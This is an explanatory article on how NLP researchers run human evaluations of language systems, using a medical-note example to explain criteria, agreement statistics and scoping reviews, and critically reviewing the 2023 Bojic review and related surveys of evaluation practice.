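# Human evaluation of language systems: what reviews of the research find missing

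## What does it mean for people to evaluate a language system?

A language system is software that takes in text, speech or data and produces text to translate, summarise, answer questions or hold a conversation. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds these systems, often rely on people to judge whether one system is better than another. Human evaluation is any study in which people rather than a program judge a language system, or in which researchers measure people while they use one. The practice is common. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) cites a count of papers on text generation at a major 2018 conference, where 20 of the 26 presented a human evaluation. Researchers now also study how these evaluations are run, and reviewers collect hundreds of them to count what they measured and what they left out.

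### An example: notes of a medical consultation

Suppose a company builds a program that writes up medical consultations. A woman sees her doctor about a cough that has lasted three weeks, and mentions in passing that penicillin gives her a rash. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation. The program takes the transcript as input, and its output is a five-line note for her medical record, covering the cough, the allergy, the examination and what the doctor advised.

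Before anyone can judge the note, someone has to decide what would make it good. Each property that judges rate is called a quality criterion. One criterion is fluency, or how well the note is written, which a judge can assess from the note alone. To assess accuracy, a judge has to compare the note with something else. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they designed an experiment, distinguishes quality relative to the input from quality relative to an outside frame of reference, such as a knowledge base. These comparisons can lead to opposite judgments. If the microphone missed the remark about penicillin, the note will leave out the allergy. A judge who checks the note against the transcript will find it accurate, but one who checks it against the patient's older records will find a dangerous omission.

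Neither judge has assessed the transcript. Input quality is how well the question, prompt or source text suits what the system is meant to handle. A transcript with a missing minute is a poor input regardless of what the program produces from it. As early as 1994, Spärck Jones's paper *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* listed properties of the input among the "environment variables" that an evaluator has to take into account.

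Spärck Jones separated the criterion from the measure used to interpret it and from the method of applying that measure. For the consultation note, the criterion might be accuracy, and the measure might be the share of the note's statements that the transcript supports. The method would cover which consultations the researchers sample and what they count as one statement. Two studies can therefore both report "accuracy" but measure different things.

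Researchers commonly collect judgements on a rating scale. For example, a doctor reads one note at a time and rates its accuracy from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (fully accurate). This is simple, but one doctor's 4 may be another's 3. In a pairwise comparison, the doctor instead sees two notes on the same consultation, from two programs, and picks the better one. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that comparisons produce more consistent judgements in some cases. However, a preference is only relative, so the better note may still be unfit for a medical record. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from one for two programs to 45 for ten.

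If the doctor scores several criteria, researchers can report each score separately, such as 4.6 for fluency and 3.1 for accuracy. In sequential evaluation, judges take the criteria in a fixed order and go on to the next only if the note passes the current one. If accuracy came before fluency, a doctor who found a false statement would stop without rating the prose. Either design can yield a composite score, which is one overall verdict computed from the separate judgements. A strict version would accept a note only if it passes on every criterion.

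### Intrinsic, extrinsic and impact evaluation

All of these judgements are intrinsic evaluation, because they concern properties of the note itself and not how anyone uses it. Extrinsic evaluation measures how well people, or a larger system, perform a task with the program's help. Researchers might give 20 doctors recordings of staged consultations with the program's notes, ask them to correct each note until they would sign it, and time them. The doctors need not rate the notes. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) gives an example with a larger system, testing whether automatic summaries are useful in a search engine.

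The usual source for the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" is a 1995 book by Karen Spärck Jones and Julia Galliers, which followed their technical report, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), *Evaluating natural language processing systems*. The book's definitions are reproduced in the workshop report *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective, while extrinsic criteria relate to its function, meaning its role in the wider "set-up" of a system and its surroundings. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one.

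The terms intrinsic and extrinsic were originally also applied to the whole set-up, including the editors, though later users of the terms tend to forget this. At that level, the speed of producing the final translation was intrinsic, and whether the translation served somebody's purpose was extrinsic. The classification therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is a summarising program alone, the time a doctor spends correcting its output is extrinsic. If the system includes the doctor, that time is intrinsic, and an extrinsic test would measure whether the next doctor to open the record makes better decisions. The usual practice now is to draw the boundary around the program, but anyone who sorts published studies into the two kinds still has to choose where to draw it.

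In a review, *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, Walter reports that the book also called for more attention to the conditions of actual use, including the characteristics of end users, and held that evaluators cannot meaningfully evaluate a general-purpose system until someone uses it for a particular task. Walter disagreed on the second point and thought the book's own method could reveal a good deal about the limits of a general system. Spärck Jones (2001) went further in emphasizing use in *Automatic language and information processing*, with the slogan "Don't look at the system, look at its role".

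A timed test with staged consultations may not show how well a system works in practice. Resnik and Lin (2010) caution that even an extrinsic evaluation may be too far removed from quality in the real world. They describe one remedy, a laboratory study in which real users perform a standard task while researchers record the time taken, the users' satisfaction and the quality of the answers.

Impact evaluation is extrinsic evaluation that measures how a deployed system changes an outcome its users care about. To evaluate the consultation program this way, a clinic would install it and compare the time its doctors spend on notes before and after, or compare doctors who have the program with doctors who do not. Reiter (2026), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, distinguishes extrinsic from impact evaluation using two real studies of consultation summaries, one on mock consultations and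 one in working clinics. A program could do well in the timed test but save no time in the clinic, perhaps because the doctors there already type their notes while the patient talks.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reiter argues that impact evaluation also avoids this problem because researchers measure the outcome they want. This holds only if they have picked the right outcome. A clinic that measured only minutes saved would record a success if its doctors stopped checking the notes. In Reiter's example of a clinical deployment, the researcher counted mistakes as well as minutes.

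### Automatic metrics and LLM judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, especially when the judges are doctors, so researchers use automatic metrics for day-to-day work. The best known is BLEU, which was developed for machine translation in 2002. It counts how many of the output's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference text written by a person, and it lowers the score of outputs that are too short.

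Suppose a reference sentence is "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and one program writes "The patient is allergic to ibuprofen". Five of its six words match, and four of its five word pairs. Another program writes "She cannot take penicillin", which is safe and nearly equivalent, but only one of its four words matches and none of its word pairs, so the dangerous sentence scores higher. Researchers compute BLEU over many sentences, where some of these accidents average out, so a single pair exaggerates the problem. But averaging doesn't remove the cause, which is that there are many good ways to write a note and the metric compares the output with only one or a few of them. Spärck Jones went further about summaries, which in her view have no correct output, "only utility judgements".

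An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of model behind current chatbots, that researchers prompt to rate another system's output. They might give it the transcript and the note and ask whether the transcript supports every statement. Unlike a count of shared words, it can match "cannot take penicillin" with "allergic to penicillin", and it costs far less than a doctor. Researchers can check whether its ratings deserve trust by comparing them with people's ratings. Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe human judgement as the gold standard for developing new metrics, so flaws in human evaluation carry over to the automatic methods that researchers validate against it.

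### Agreement between judges

If two doctors read the same notes and reach different verdicts, their average means little. Inter-annotator agreement is a statistic for how far different judges give the same ratings to the same items. Suppose two doctors each label ten notes as accurate or inaccurate:

| | Second doctor: accurate | Second doctor: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: accurate | 7 | 1 |
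| First doctor: inaccurate | 1 | 1 |

The two doctors agree on eight notes out of ten, or 80%. But each called eight of the ten notes accurate, so they would often agree by chance. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "accurate" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both "inaccurate" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for an expected agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two judges, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the doctors had agreed on four accurate and four inaccurate notes and disagreed on the other two, with each doctor calling one of them accurate, they would still have agreed on 80% of the notes, but kappa would be 0.6.

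Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. Two doctors working from the same faulty transcript will both miss a penicillin allergy that it omits. Low agreement may come from careless judges, a vague question, or notes on which competent doctors differ.

### How a review of evaluations works

Learning how researchers in general evaluate their systems requires reading many papers systematically. A scoping review does this by using a stated search and stated inclusion rules to map what researchers have studied and how. *Scoping studies* (Arksey and O'Malley, 2005) gave the method its first framework, which has five stages: set the question, search for studies, select among them, record the same information about each, and report the result.

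In the running example, the reviewers might ask how researchers evaluate programs that write consultation notes. They search databases for set terms, then screen the results and discard papers that do not fit their rules. They usually screen first by title and abstract and then by full text, often with two people deciding independently. Screening can remove most of the results. Arksey and O'Malley's own review, on support for people who care for someone with mental health problems, began with 3,867 references and kept 204. For data extraction, the reviewers fill in one form per paper, with entries such as the number of judges, the criteria and whether anyone measured time.

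Reviewers can document these steps with PRISMA-ScR, a checklist drawn up by an expert panel. *PRISMA Extension for Scoping Reviews (PRISMA-ScR)* (Tricco, Lillie and colleagues, 2018) lists 20 essential items and two optional ones. For instance, reviewers should print at least one complete search so that others can repeat it, and report how many papers they excluded at each stage and why. Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed the checklist in *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, which maps human evaluation at five NLP conferences. PRISMA-ScR covers only reporting and, as the later guidance article *Scoping reviews* points out, is not a guide to conducting the review, so a team can satisfy every item and still have searched too narrowly.

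A systematic review answers a narrower question from all eligible studies, usually after assessing their quality. One such question is whether automatic notes reduce the time doctors spend on records, compared with writing by hand. The reviewers would check each study for weaknesses that could bias it, such as comparing fast doctors with slow ones, and weigh its results accordingly. Scoping reviews generally omit this quality assessment, and both optional items in PRISMA-ScR concern it. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Systematic review or scoping review?* that a scoping review can therefore offer only limited guidance for practice.

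Suppose a scoping review of 100 papers on consultation notes finds two that measured time in a clinic. If the search was sound, this is good evidence that such measurement is rare in the literature searched. But reviewers can record only what the papers report, so a team that timed its doctors without mentioning it counts as a team that did not. The count can also make a field look better than it is, because the two clinic studies might both be worthless. Arksey and O'Malley note that a scoping study will not necessarily reveal a gap where research exists but is poor.

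The other 98 papers may still be right about which program is better. If accurate notes reliably save doctors time, measuring only accuracy misses little. To find out, researchers would have to measure both accuracy and time saved for the same programs and see whether the rankings differ.

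## What did the 2023 scoping review examine, and what did it find missing?

For their scoping review of language systems in general, Bojic and colleagues read 173 conference papers that included a human evaluation and recorded how each team had run it. None of the papers had people evaluate the system's inputs, and none reported that one quality criterion depended on another. Only 20 measured how well a system served a wider task, and 13 of those also rated properties of the output in the usual way.

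Bojic and colleagues published the review in September 2023 in the proceedings of a workshop on human evaluation. It fills only a few pages of a twelve-page paper. In the rest, they propose a framework for evaluating systems and describe a trial of it with sleep coaches. They reviewed the literature to design the framework, which is meant to close all three gaps they name.

### How the reviewers found and read the papers

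The reviewers chose the five venues with the highest h5-index in Google Scholar's computational linguistics category. A venue's h5-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. Three are conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and its regional chapters: ACL, NAACL (North America) and EACL (Europe). The other two are EMNLP, on empirical methods, and COLING, an international conference on computational linguistics.

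On 24 April 2023 the reviewers searched Google Scholar for the phrase "human evaluation" in papers from these venues dated 2019 or later. They ran one search across all five venues and then a separate search for each, to pick up papers the combined search had missed. The searches returned 203 papers, or 202 after they removed a duplicate. Two reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, with a third to settle disagreements, and dropped 16 papers. They read the remaining 186 in full and dropped 13 more, which left 173.

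The reviewers included only peer-reviewed papers in English that reported empirical research in which people judged how well a system performed. They excluded literature reviews, preprints, book chapters and commentaries, as well as studies in which people judged text for some other purpose, such as improving the system.

The 2023 scoping review kept 85% of the papers its search found, whereas Arksey and O'Malley kept about 5% in their review of support for carers. A high yield saves a lot of reading, but it also suggests that the search may have missed relevant studies. A search wide enough to catch studies with unusual vocabulary normally brings in many irrelevant papers too.

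Three reviewers designed a data extraction form that drew on four earlier papers about evaluation practice. They tested it on three randomly chosen articles, then extracted the data independently and discussed unclear cases. They do not report how often they agreed. An agreement statistic would have helped because some entries required judgement, especially whether an evaluation was intrinsic or extrinsic.

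### What the 173 papers reported

Bojic and colleagues counted the following:

| What the paper reported | Papers (of 173) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | 144 | 83% |
| Evaluators' background | 122 | 71% |
| Rating scale | 118 | 68% |
| Random choice of items | 103 | 60% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 58 | 34% |
| Comparison instead of a scale | 39 | 23% |
| Statistical test | 28 | 16% |
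| Steps to reduce bias | 24 | 14% |
| Intrinsic evaluation only | 153 | 88% |
| Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation | 13 | 8% |
| Extrinsic evaluation only | 7 | 4% |

The median study had three evaluators and 100 items. Of the 144 papers that gave a number of evaluators, 107 had five or fewer and only 26 had ten or more.

With samples of this size, one system can easily come out ahead by chance. Suppose evaluators compare two systems on 100 items and prefer the new one 55 times. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 37% of the time. A statistical test would show this, but only 28 papers included one.

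The entry on bias mostly concerns order effects. A judge who has read 90 summaries may be tired by the last ten, and one who has just seen an excellent answer may mark the next too harshly. Researchers can vary or randomise the order of the items, or have several judges rate the same item. The share of teams that do this may be higher than 14%, because this detail is easy to leave out of a short paper.

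Bojic and colleagues take the 83% for the number of evaluators as a sign of consistent reporting, but Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found much less consistent reporting in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. They examined 116 papers from the ACL conference and the journal TACL, looking for human evaluations they could repeat. In 59 of the papers, just over half, they could not tell how many people had taken part.

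However, the two teams found similar shares of papers that described who the evaluators were, 71% in one sample and 68% in the other. The samples are therefore probably not so different, and the teams may have counted different things. Belz and colleagues wanted the number of unique participants. A paper may report that three crowdworkers rated each output but not whether there were three workers in all or 60. If Bojic and colleagues accepted such statements, their median of three partly reflects the number of judges per item, and the studies involved more people than it suggests.

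### The three gaps

The review found that all 173 papers confined human evaluation to the system's outputs. This presumably means that no paper mentioned rating the inputs, since it is unlikely that every team wrote down that it had not. But some researchers did attend to input quality without rating it. Bojic and colleagues describe a study of dialogue systems by Zeng and Nie (2021), who filtered their inputs before the human evaluation began by leaving out discussions that were hard to understand. These discussions were inputs because a dialogue system has to respond to the preceding discussion. Zeng and Nie did not report rating the inputs or relate their quality to the quality of the replies.

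The inclusion rules also made a zero more likely. Researchers who build a test set may have people check the questions before any system answers them. A paper that reported only that check would not qualify, because nobody in it judged a system's performance. The zero therefore shows that no included study had its evaluators rate the inputs as well as the system, but it is weaker evidence that nobody had checked those inputs earlier.

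Bojic and colleagues looked for dependencies between criteria, including evaluations in which the order of the criteria mattered or judges stopped early after a poor result. They also looked for papers that related the quality of one criterion to that of another, and found none. In their conclusion, they describe "limited consideration" of such dependencies, which is milder than what they found.

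Missing details are a more serious problem here, because a rule such as "skip fluency if the summary is false" would normally appear in the instructions to the judges, and most papers do not publish those. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) found that only 202 of 677 papers related to human evaluation had released their guidelines. Even long correspondence with the researchers may not reveal everything they did. When Belz and colleagues contacted the teams whose experiments they hoped to repeat, they sometimes learned of further steps in the procedure only by coincidence.

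One of the guidelines that Ruan and colleagues reprint does make one criterion depend on another. In a study by Padmakumar and He (2022), crowdworkers were told to choose the more descriptive or figurative of two captions for an image, but never to choose a caption irrelevant to the image unless both were irrelevant. Ruan and colleagues collected their guidelines from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers, so at least one evaluation at these venues linked its criteria. Readers can't tell whether it was among the 173, because Bojic and colleagues anonymised most of the papers they reviewed. The example doesn't show that the practice is common, but it does show that a count of zero in the sample doesn't mean there were no cases at the venues.

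Of the 173 papers, 20 (12%) included extrinsic evaluation, which measures performance on a task. The figure usually quoted is 4%, but that counts only the papers that used extrinsic evaluation alone and leaves out the 13 that used both extrinsic and intrinsic evaluation.

The number of papers counted as extrinsic depends on how the reviewers applied the term. Bojic and colleagues define extrinsic evaluation by a system's ability to perform "an over-arching task with a real-world application". In their own trial, though, they apply the term to health coaches' ratings of whether questions were relevant and answers clear. Those ratings are intrinsic by the usual definition, since they concern properties of the text. If the reviewers classified the 173 papers as loosely, some of the 20 may not have measured a task at all. The numbers are so small that moving three papers into or out of the purely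 extrinsic group would change its share from 4% to about 6% or 2%.

Some ordinary precautions were not much more common than extrinsic evaluation. Statistical tests appeared in 28 papers and steps against bias in 24, compared with 20 for extrinsic evaluation of any kind. The review does not list tests or bias among its three gaps, probably in part because its framework does not address either.

### How much of the literature the search reached

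The review's 173 papers are about 2% of the more than 8,400 main-conference papers that the five venues accepted from 2019 to 2022. That total comes from ACL's *Conference Acceptance Rates*, which has no entry for EMNLP or NAACL in 2022. EMNLP (2022) reports 829 main-conference papers for that year, which are included in the total, but NAACL 2022 is not.

Most of those papers probably did not include a human evaluation, so 2% understates the review's coverage of the relevant work. Ruan and colleagues provide a better comparison. They collected 3,233 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL for 2020 to 2022, and 677 of them, or 21%, matched "human evaluation" or "manual assessment". At that rate, more than 1,700 of the 8,400 papers would match, and the 203 that Bojic and colleagues found would be about one in nine of those. This estimate is rough because Ruan and colleagues took their papers from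 a website that links papers to code, so their sample may not be typical, and because a paper can mention human evaluation without conducting one.

The search by Belz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They searched only the ACL main conference and TACL, from 2018 to July 2022, for papers containing both "participants" and "human evaluation". They found 177 papers, though a narrower query over fewer venues should have found far fewer than the scoping review did.

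Google Scholar is the most likely reason for the shortfall. *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews* concludes that Google Scholar cannot replace traditional citation databases, partly because it limits how many results it displays and does not disclose how it ranks them. The same study found that its advanced search does not fully handle combined terms, which is consistent with the reviewers having to repeat their search separately for each venue. The venue filter may also have missed papers, because the reviewers searched for abbreviations such as "ACL", while many ACL proceedings spell out the association's name in their formal titles. Belz and colleagues avoided these problems by searching the ACL Anthology, the field's own archive.

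A small sample can still be representative if the missing papers resemble those the search found. There is no obvious reason why they would differ much on inputs and dependencies, but they probably differ on extrinsic evaluation, because researchers who time doctors as they correct notes may call their work a user study, a task-based evaluation or a randomised trial, and never write "human evaluation". Belz and colleagues, who searched for the same phrase, acknowledge that they may have missed papers that use other terms. The search probably found rating studies more reliably than task-based ones, and so made extrinsic evaluation look rarer than it was.

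Restricting the review to five venues skews the count in the same direction. In *NLG Evaluation*, a history of how researchers evaluate text generation, Reiter (2026) notes that high-quality evaluations now appear in other fields, notably medicine. These include randomised controlled trials, which Reiter calls very rare in NLP. A hospital's trial of a note-writing program would probably appear in a medical journal, and Bojic and colleagues did not search those. Their count describes what NLP researchers publish at their main conferences, so it cannot show how often anyone tests a language system on a real task.

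Excluding secondary research is less of a concern, because a literature review contains no new evaluation and including one would risk counting the same studies twice. The review lists its limitations as the small sample, the few venues, the restriction to English and possible errors in data extraction.

The paper also reports its sample size inconsistently. The introduction refers to "more than 200 papers" from the last three years, but the methods section describes 173 papers from a period of more than four years. The larger number is presumably the 203 search results before screening. All the percentages are based on 173, so the error does not affect them, but repeating the introduction's figure would overstate the sample.

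The search took place in April 2023, before that year's ACL and EMNLP conferences, so the sample covers almost no evaluation done since large language models came into wide use. Reiter reports that many researchers now use LLM judges, and that more of those who still use human evaluators ask experts to mark specific problems in a text instead of rating it on a scale. The 68% figure for rating scales may therefore be too high for current work. Reiter still finds very little evaluation of real-world impact in 2026, so there is less reason to think the third gap has closed.

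### How precise the percentages are

Even a perfectly random sample of 173 papers would give slightly different percentages from the whole literature. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how large this error might be, and it works well for small counts. If a share p of n papers has some feature, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This means that about 95 of every 100 random samples would give an interval containing the true share. For the seven purely extrinsic papers, p is 0.040 and the formula gives 0.050 ± 0.031, or roughly 2% to 8%. For the 20 papers with any extrinsic evaluation, the interval is roughly 8% to 17%.

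If a share q of all papers evaluated inputs, the probability that 173 random papers would include none of them is (1 − q)¹⁷³. This probability is 5% when q is about 1.7%, so finding none in a random sample would make a share much above 1.7% unlikely. It would not rule out a share of 1%, because 173 random papers would then include none about 18% of the time. Among 1,700 human evaluations, 1% would be 17 papers. The same calculation applies to dependencies between criteria, so finding none in the sample would be compatible with a handful of studies like the one on image captions.

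These intervals account only for random sampling error, and they assume that every relevant paper was equally likely to enter the sample. That assumption does not hold here, because Google Scholar and the search phrase determined which papers the reviewers saw. The formula for the intervals uses only paper counts, so it cannot correct for this.

Suppose there are 1,000 human evaluations, of which 800 only rate outputs and 200 measure a task. A search finds 20% of the rating studies but only 8% of the task-based ones, because they use different words. The reviewers would have 160 rating studies and 16 task-based ones, a sample about as large as the real one. They would report that 9% of evaluations measure a task, with an interval of roughly 6% to 14%, although the true share is 20%. A larger sample from the same search would only narrow the interval around 9%.

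The detection rates in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Reviewers could avoid the problem by drawing papers at random from the proceedings and checking each for a human evaluation, whatever the paper calls it. If about 21% of papers contain one, reviewers would have to check about 830 papers to find 173.

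## Which measures do human evaluations use, and do other reviews agree?

An earlier review, *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020), avoided the search problem that weakens the 2023 counts. The reviewers started with all 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 by the two specialist meetings on text generation, which merged in 2016. They skimmed the headings, searched the text for "human", "subject" and "eval", and kept 217 papers that seemed likely to contain a human evaluation, of which 165 did. Their definition included measurements of how well users performed a task, so a paper that timed doctors could be included even if it never used the phrase "human evaluation".

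The sample is close to a complete count for specialists in text generation, but it leaves out the many other researchers who generate text and publish elsewhere.

### One name for several criteria

The 165 papers contained 478 evaluations, about three per paper. Each covered a single criterion, and the criteria went by 204 different names. For each evaluation, Howcroft and colleagues copied the name, the definition and the question put to the judges, where the paper gave them, and described in their own words what the judges had actually assessed. They then grouped the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing. This left 71 distinct criteria, so about two-thirds of the names were redundant.

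A measure's name can mislead readers when papers use it to mean different things. Papers that reported "fluency" used the word in 15 different ways. Some meant grammaticality, others readability, and others how human the text seemed. About half of these meanings combined several such properties in one score. (The published list repeats one combination, so the correct count may be 14.) "Readability" had ten meanings and "coherence" had eight.

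Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, describe how three papers from 2020 defined fluency. One team defined it as being grammatical and syntactically well formed. Another also required the text to make logical sense. The third gave little more than the word itself. Suppose a program writes, "The patient is allergic to penicillin because the cough has lasted three weeks." A judge using the first definition would give this sentence full marks for fluency, while a judge using the second would mark it down. If the first team reported a score of 4.6 for its program and the second reported 3.9, readers couldn't tell from those scores which program writes better notes.

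Sorting evaluations by what their criteria mean, rather than what they are called, also changes which criteria look common. Fluency is one of the most frequent names, but as a meaning it tied for seventh, with 17 evaluations. Grammaticality and usefulness for a task or information need tied for first, with 39 each. Usefulness here includes asking judges whether a description would help them choose an area to buy a house in, so its high rank is consistent with the 2023 finding that few studies measure a task. Only 35 of the 478 evaluations (7%) measured how well people performed a task.

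Howcroft and colleagues found that papers gave no definition of the criterion for 279 evaluations (58%), no question or prompt for 311 (65%) and not even a name for 98 (21%). They had to infer what the judges had assessed, and they often inferred different things. They measured their own agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for any number of annotators. When they tried out their scheme on ten papers, alpha for the choice of criterion was 0.20. On a second set of papers, with a revised scheme, it was 0.12 for all nine annotators working alone and 0.25 for the five who agreed most with everyone else. They revised the scheme once more before the final round but report no third test.

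A different team might therefore have counted 60 criteria, or 90. The counts of missing definitions and questions are more dependable, because checking whether a paper prints a definition takes less judgement than working out what an undefined word meant.

Other surveys reach the same conclusion, but not all of them add evidence. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, concludes that differing definitions make results hard to compare, but it takes its figures on this point from Howcroft's data. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) is more independent because it reviews papers on creative text from two conferences held in 2020, after the period Howcroft covers. It reports no consensus on how to run an evaluation.

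### Evaluators, scales and statistics in earlier reviews

In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) examined 89 papers from 2018, 51 from the specialist text-generation conference and 38 from ACL. The median study had four annotators and 100 items, close to the three annotators and 100 items in the 2023 review. The number of items ranged from 2 to 5,400.

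The two reviews differ on other points. Only 55% of the evaluations from 2018 gave the number of participants and 12.5% reported agreement between them, both far below the 2023 figures. But a third included a statistical test, about twice the share in the 2023 sample. The reviews cover different venues and may have used different counting methods, so these gaps are poor evidence that practice improved or got worse. Where papers reported agreement, it was usually between 0.3 and 0.5, which is low enough that a different set of judges could change a close result.

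The median of four annotators combines papers with two different designs. In 14 papers, one to four experts judged the output, and in 13 papers, 10 to 60 ordinary readers did. Van der Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Lentz and De Jong in which experts noticed problems that readers missed, but predicted the readers' verdicts only to a limited extent. A doctor is both expert and reader for a note in a medical record, so a doctor can judge it in both roles. If a leaflet explains the diagnosis to the patient, doctors can check the facts, but patients have to judge whether it is clear.

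Extrinsic evaluation was even rarer in this sample, appearing in three papers (3%). *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), a later journal article by four of the same researchers, still found little agreement on how to evaluate and described the evaluations it covered as mostly intrinsic.

Researchers also often misuse the scales. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences and found that 63% used a rating scale or a Likert scale, most often with five points. A rating scale is a single question, while a Likert scale is a set of statements about the same thing, such as "the note is complete" and "the note leaves out nothing I need". Judges say how far they agree with each statement, and researchers add up the answers. Of the 37 papers with a Likert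 scale, only one used it this way. The others analysed each statement separately.

Averaging the scores can do more harm, because a mean clearly makes sense only when the distances between points on the scale are equal. This is true of an interval scale, but on an ordinal scale only the order of the points is known. Amidei and colleagues found 68 papers that treated their ratings as interval data, and only three gave a reason.

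Suppose five doctors rate the accuracy of notes from two programs on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Second program | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 4 |

The first program has the higher mean. But if the doctors consider a 1 barely worse than a 2, so that it should count as 1.9, the second program's mean rises to 3.16 and the order reverses. The median, which does not depend on the distances between ratings, favours the second program. But it does not show that two of the five doctors found that program's notes very inaccurate, which may matter more to a clinic than either average. Amidei and colleagues accept that statistical tests designed for interval data often work well enough on ordinal data. They want researchers to choose their statistical methods before collecting the ratings and to explain the choice.

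### A standard list of criteria

QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy, is an attempt to give criteria fixed names and definitions. An interactive version appeared in 2024 and the full description in 2025. Belz and colleagues extended Howcroft's 71 criteria to 92, then tested the list on 455 further human and automatic evaluations from 120 randomly selected ACL papers published from 2022 to 2024. These required only 19 new criteria, nearly all for automatic metrics, for a total of 111. A conference paper on the same taxonomy, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), gives the total as 114.

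The list needed few additions, which suggests that it covers most of what human evaluations assess. However, the people who built the taxonomy also decided which evaluations fitted it, and the low agreement in Howcroft's tests shows that people often disagree on such decisions.

QCET classifies evaluations only by what counts as a better system. In one study, eight people booked flights by talking to a program. In another, 200 people looked things up with two search algorithms. Both teams recorded how long the users took. The studies differ in the number of users, the task and the form of interaction, but both belong under "task completion speed" because a better system in each is one that lets people finish sooner.

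QCET sorts criteria in three ways. The most important for comparing studies is the frame of reference. Besides the output in itself, the input and something external, the 2025 version separates out comparison with a target output, such as a text that a person wrote from the same input. For the consultation note, the four kinds look like this:

| Frame of reference | Example of a question about the note |
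|---|---|
| The output alone | Is the note grammatical? |
| The input | Does the transcript support every statement? |
| A target output | How similar is it to the note the doctor wrote? |
| Something external | Does it fit the patient's older records? |

The taxonomy also distinguishes three types of quality. Correctness is the absence of errors, so a text can in principle be perfect. Goodness covers qualities such as clarity, which can usually be improved a little. Features are properties that may or may not be desirable, such as a formal tone. A criterion can concern a text's form, its content or both. For example, misspelling a drug's name is an error of form, while naming the wrong drug is an error of content.

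Usefulness falls under the external frame because the same note can be useful for a follow-up visit but useless for an insurance claim. A judge who sees only the note and the transcript has no basis for rating how useful the note is.

None of the frames involves judging the input itself, but this does not support the 2023 finding that nobody rates inputs. Belz and colleagues restrict the taxonomy to the quality of outputs, broadly understood to include users' interactions with them, so it would have had no category for a paper that rated its input transcripts.

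### Reading 14,171 papers with language models

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to annotate 14,171 papers, at a total cost of around 50 dollars. These were the main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and the specialist text-generation conference from 2020 to 2025. Annotating one paper by hand took 25 to 30 minutes in Howcroft's review, so annotating them all that way would have taken about 6,000 to 7,000 hours.

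The researchers had three models process the full text of each paper and answer whether it dealt with text generation, whether it used automatic metrics, whether it used LLM judges, and whether it used human evaluation. For each "yes", the models also copied out a supporting passage and details such as the criteria. The researchers took the majority answer and used a fourth model to check the results against the paper. They then removed tasks such as writing code, where running the program shows whether the output is right, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers.

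Eleven researchers checked the models' answers on 110 papers, with two people reading each paper. The models' final answer matched the people's in 90% of cases on whether a paper contained a human evaluation, and in 95% on whether it used LLM judges. The two human readers agreed with each other in 92% and 89% of cases, respectively, so the models did about as well as a second person would have. In a separate check of 120 papers that the models had rejected as not about text generation, both human readers agreed with the models on 117.

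The models missed none of the human evaluations in the sample, but human readers judged that a quarter of the papers the models flagged as having one did not count. The models had wrongly classed most of these papers as text generation, and the later filter by task removed many of them. When people and models agreed that a paper was about text generation, they also agreed 96% of the time on whether it had a human evaluation. The published shares may therefore be too high, but probably not by much.

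The results on criteria are weaker. The models extracted 7,418 different strings for criteria, including spelling and capitalisation variants, and a language model assigned them to a slightly extended version of QCET. Two people rated a sample of 155 assignments, and their average ratings were 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But the model had only the name of each criterion, not the paper's definition. It would file "fluency" under fluency even if the paper meant grammaticality, the confusion QCET is supposed to remove. The counts therefore show which words researchers use.

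By that measure, the criteria that people judge most often are fluency, relevance to the input and factual truth. For LLM judges, the top three are correctness, factual truth and relevance. Their top ten also includes usefulness, which researchers usually call "helpfulness", and the absence of toxic or harmful content, but not fluency. An LLM judge's helpfulness rating does not measure whether the answer helped anyone.

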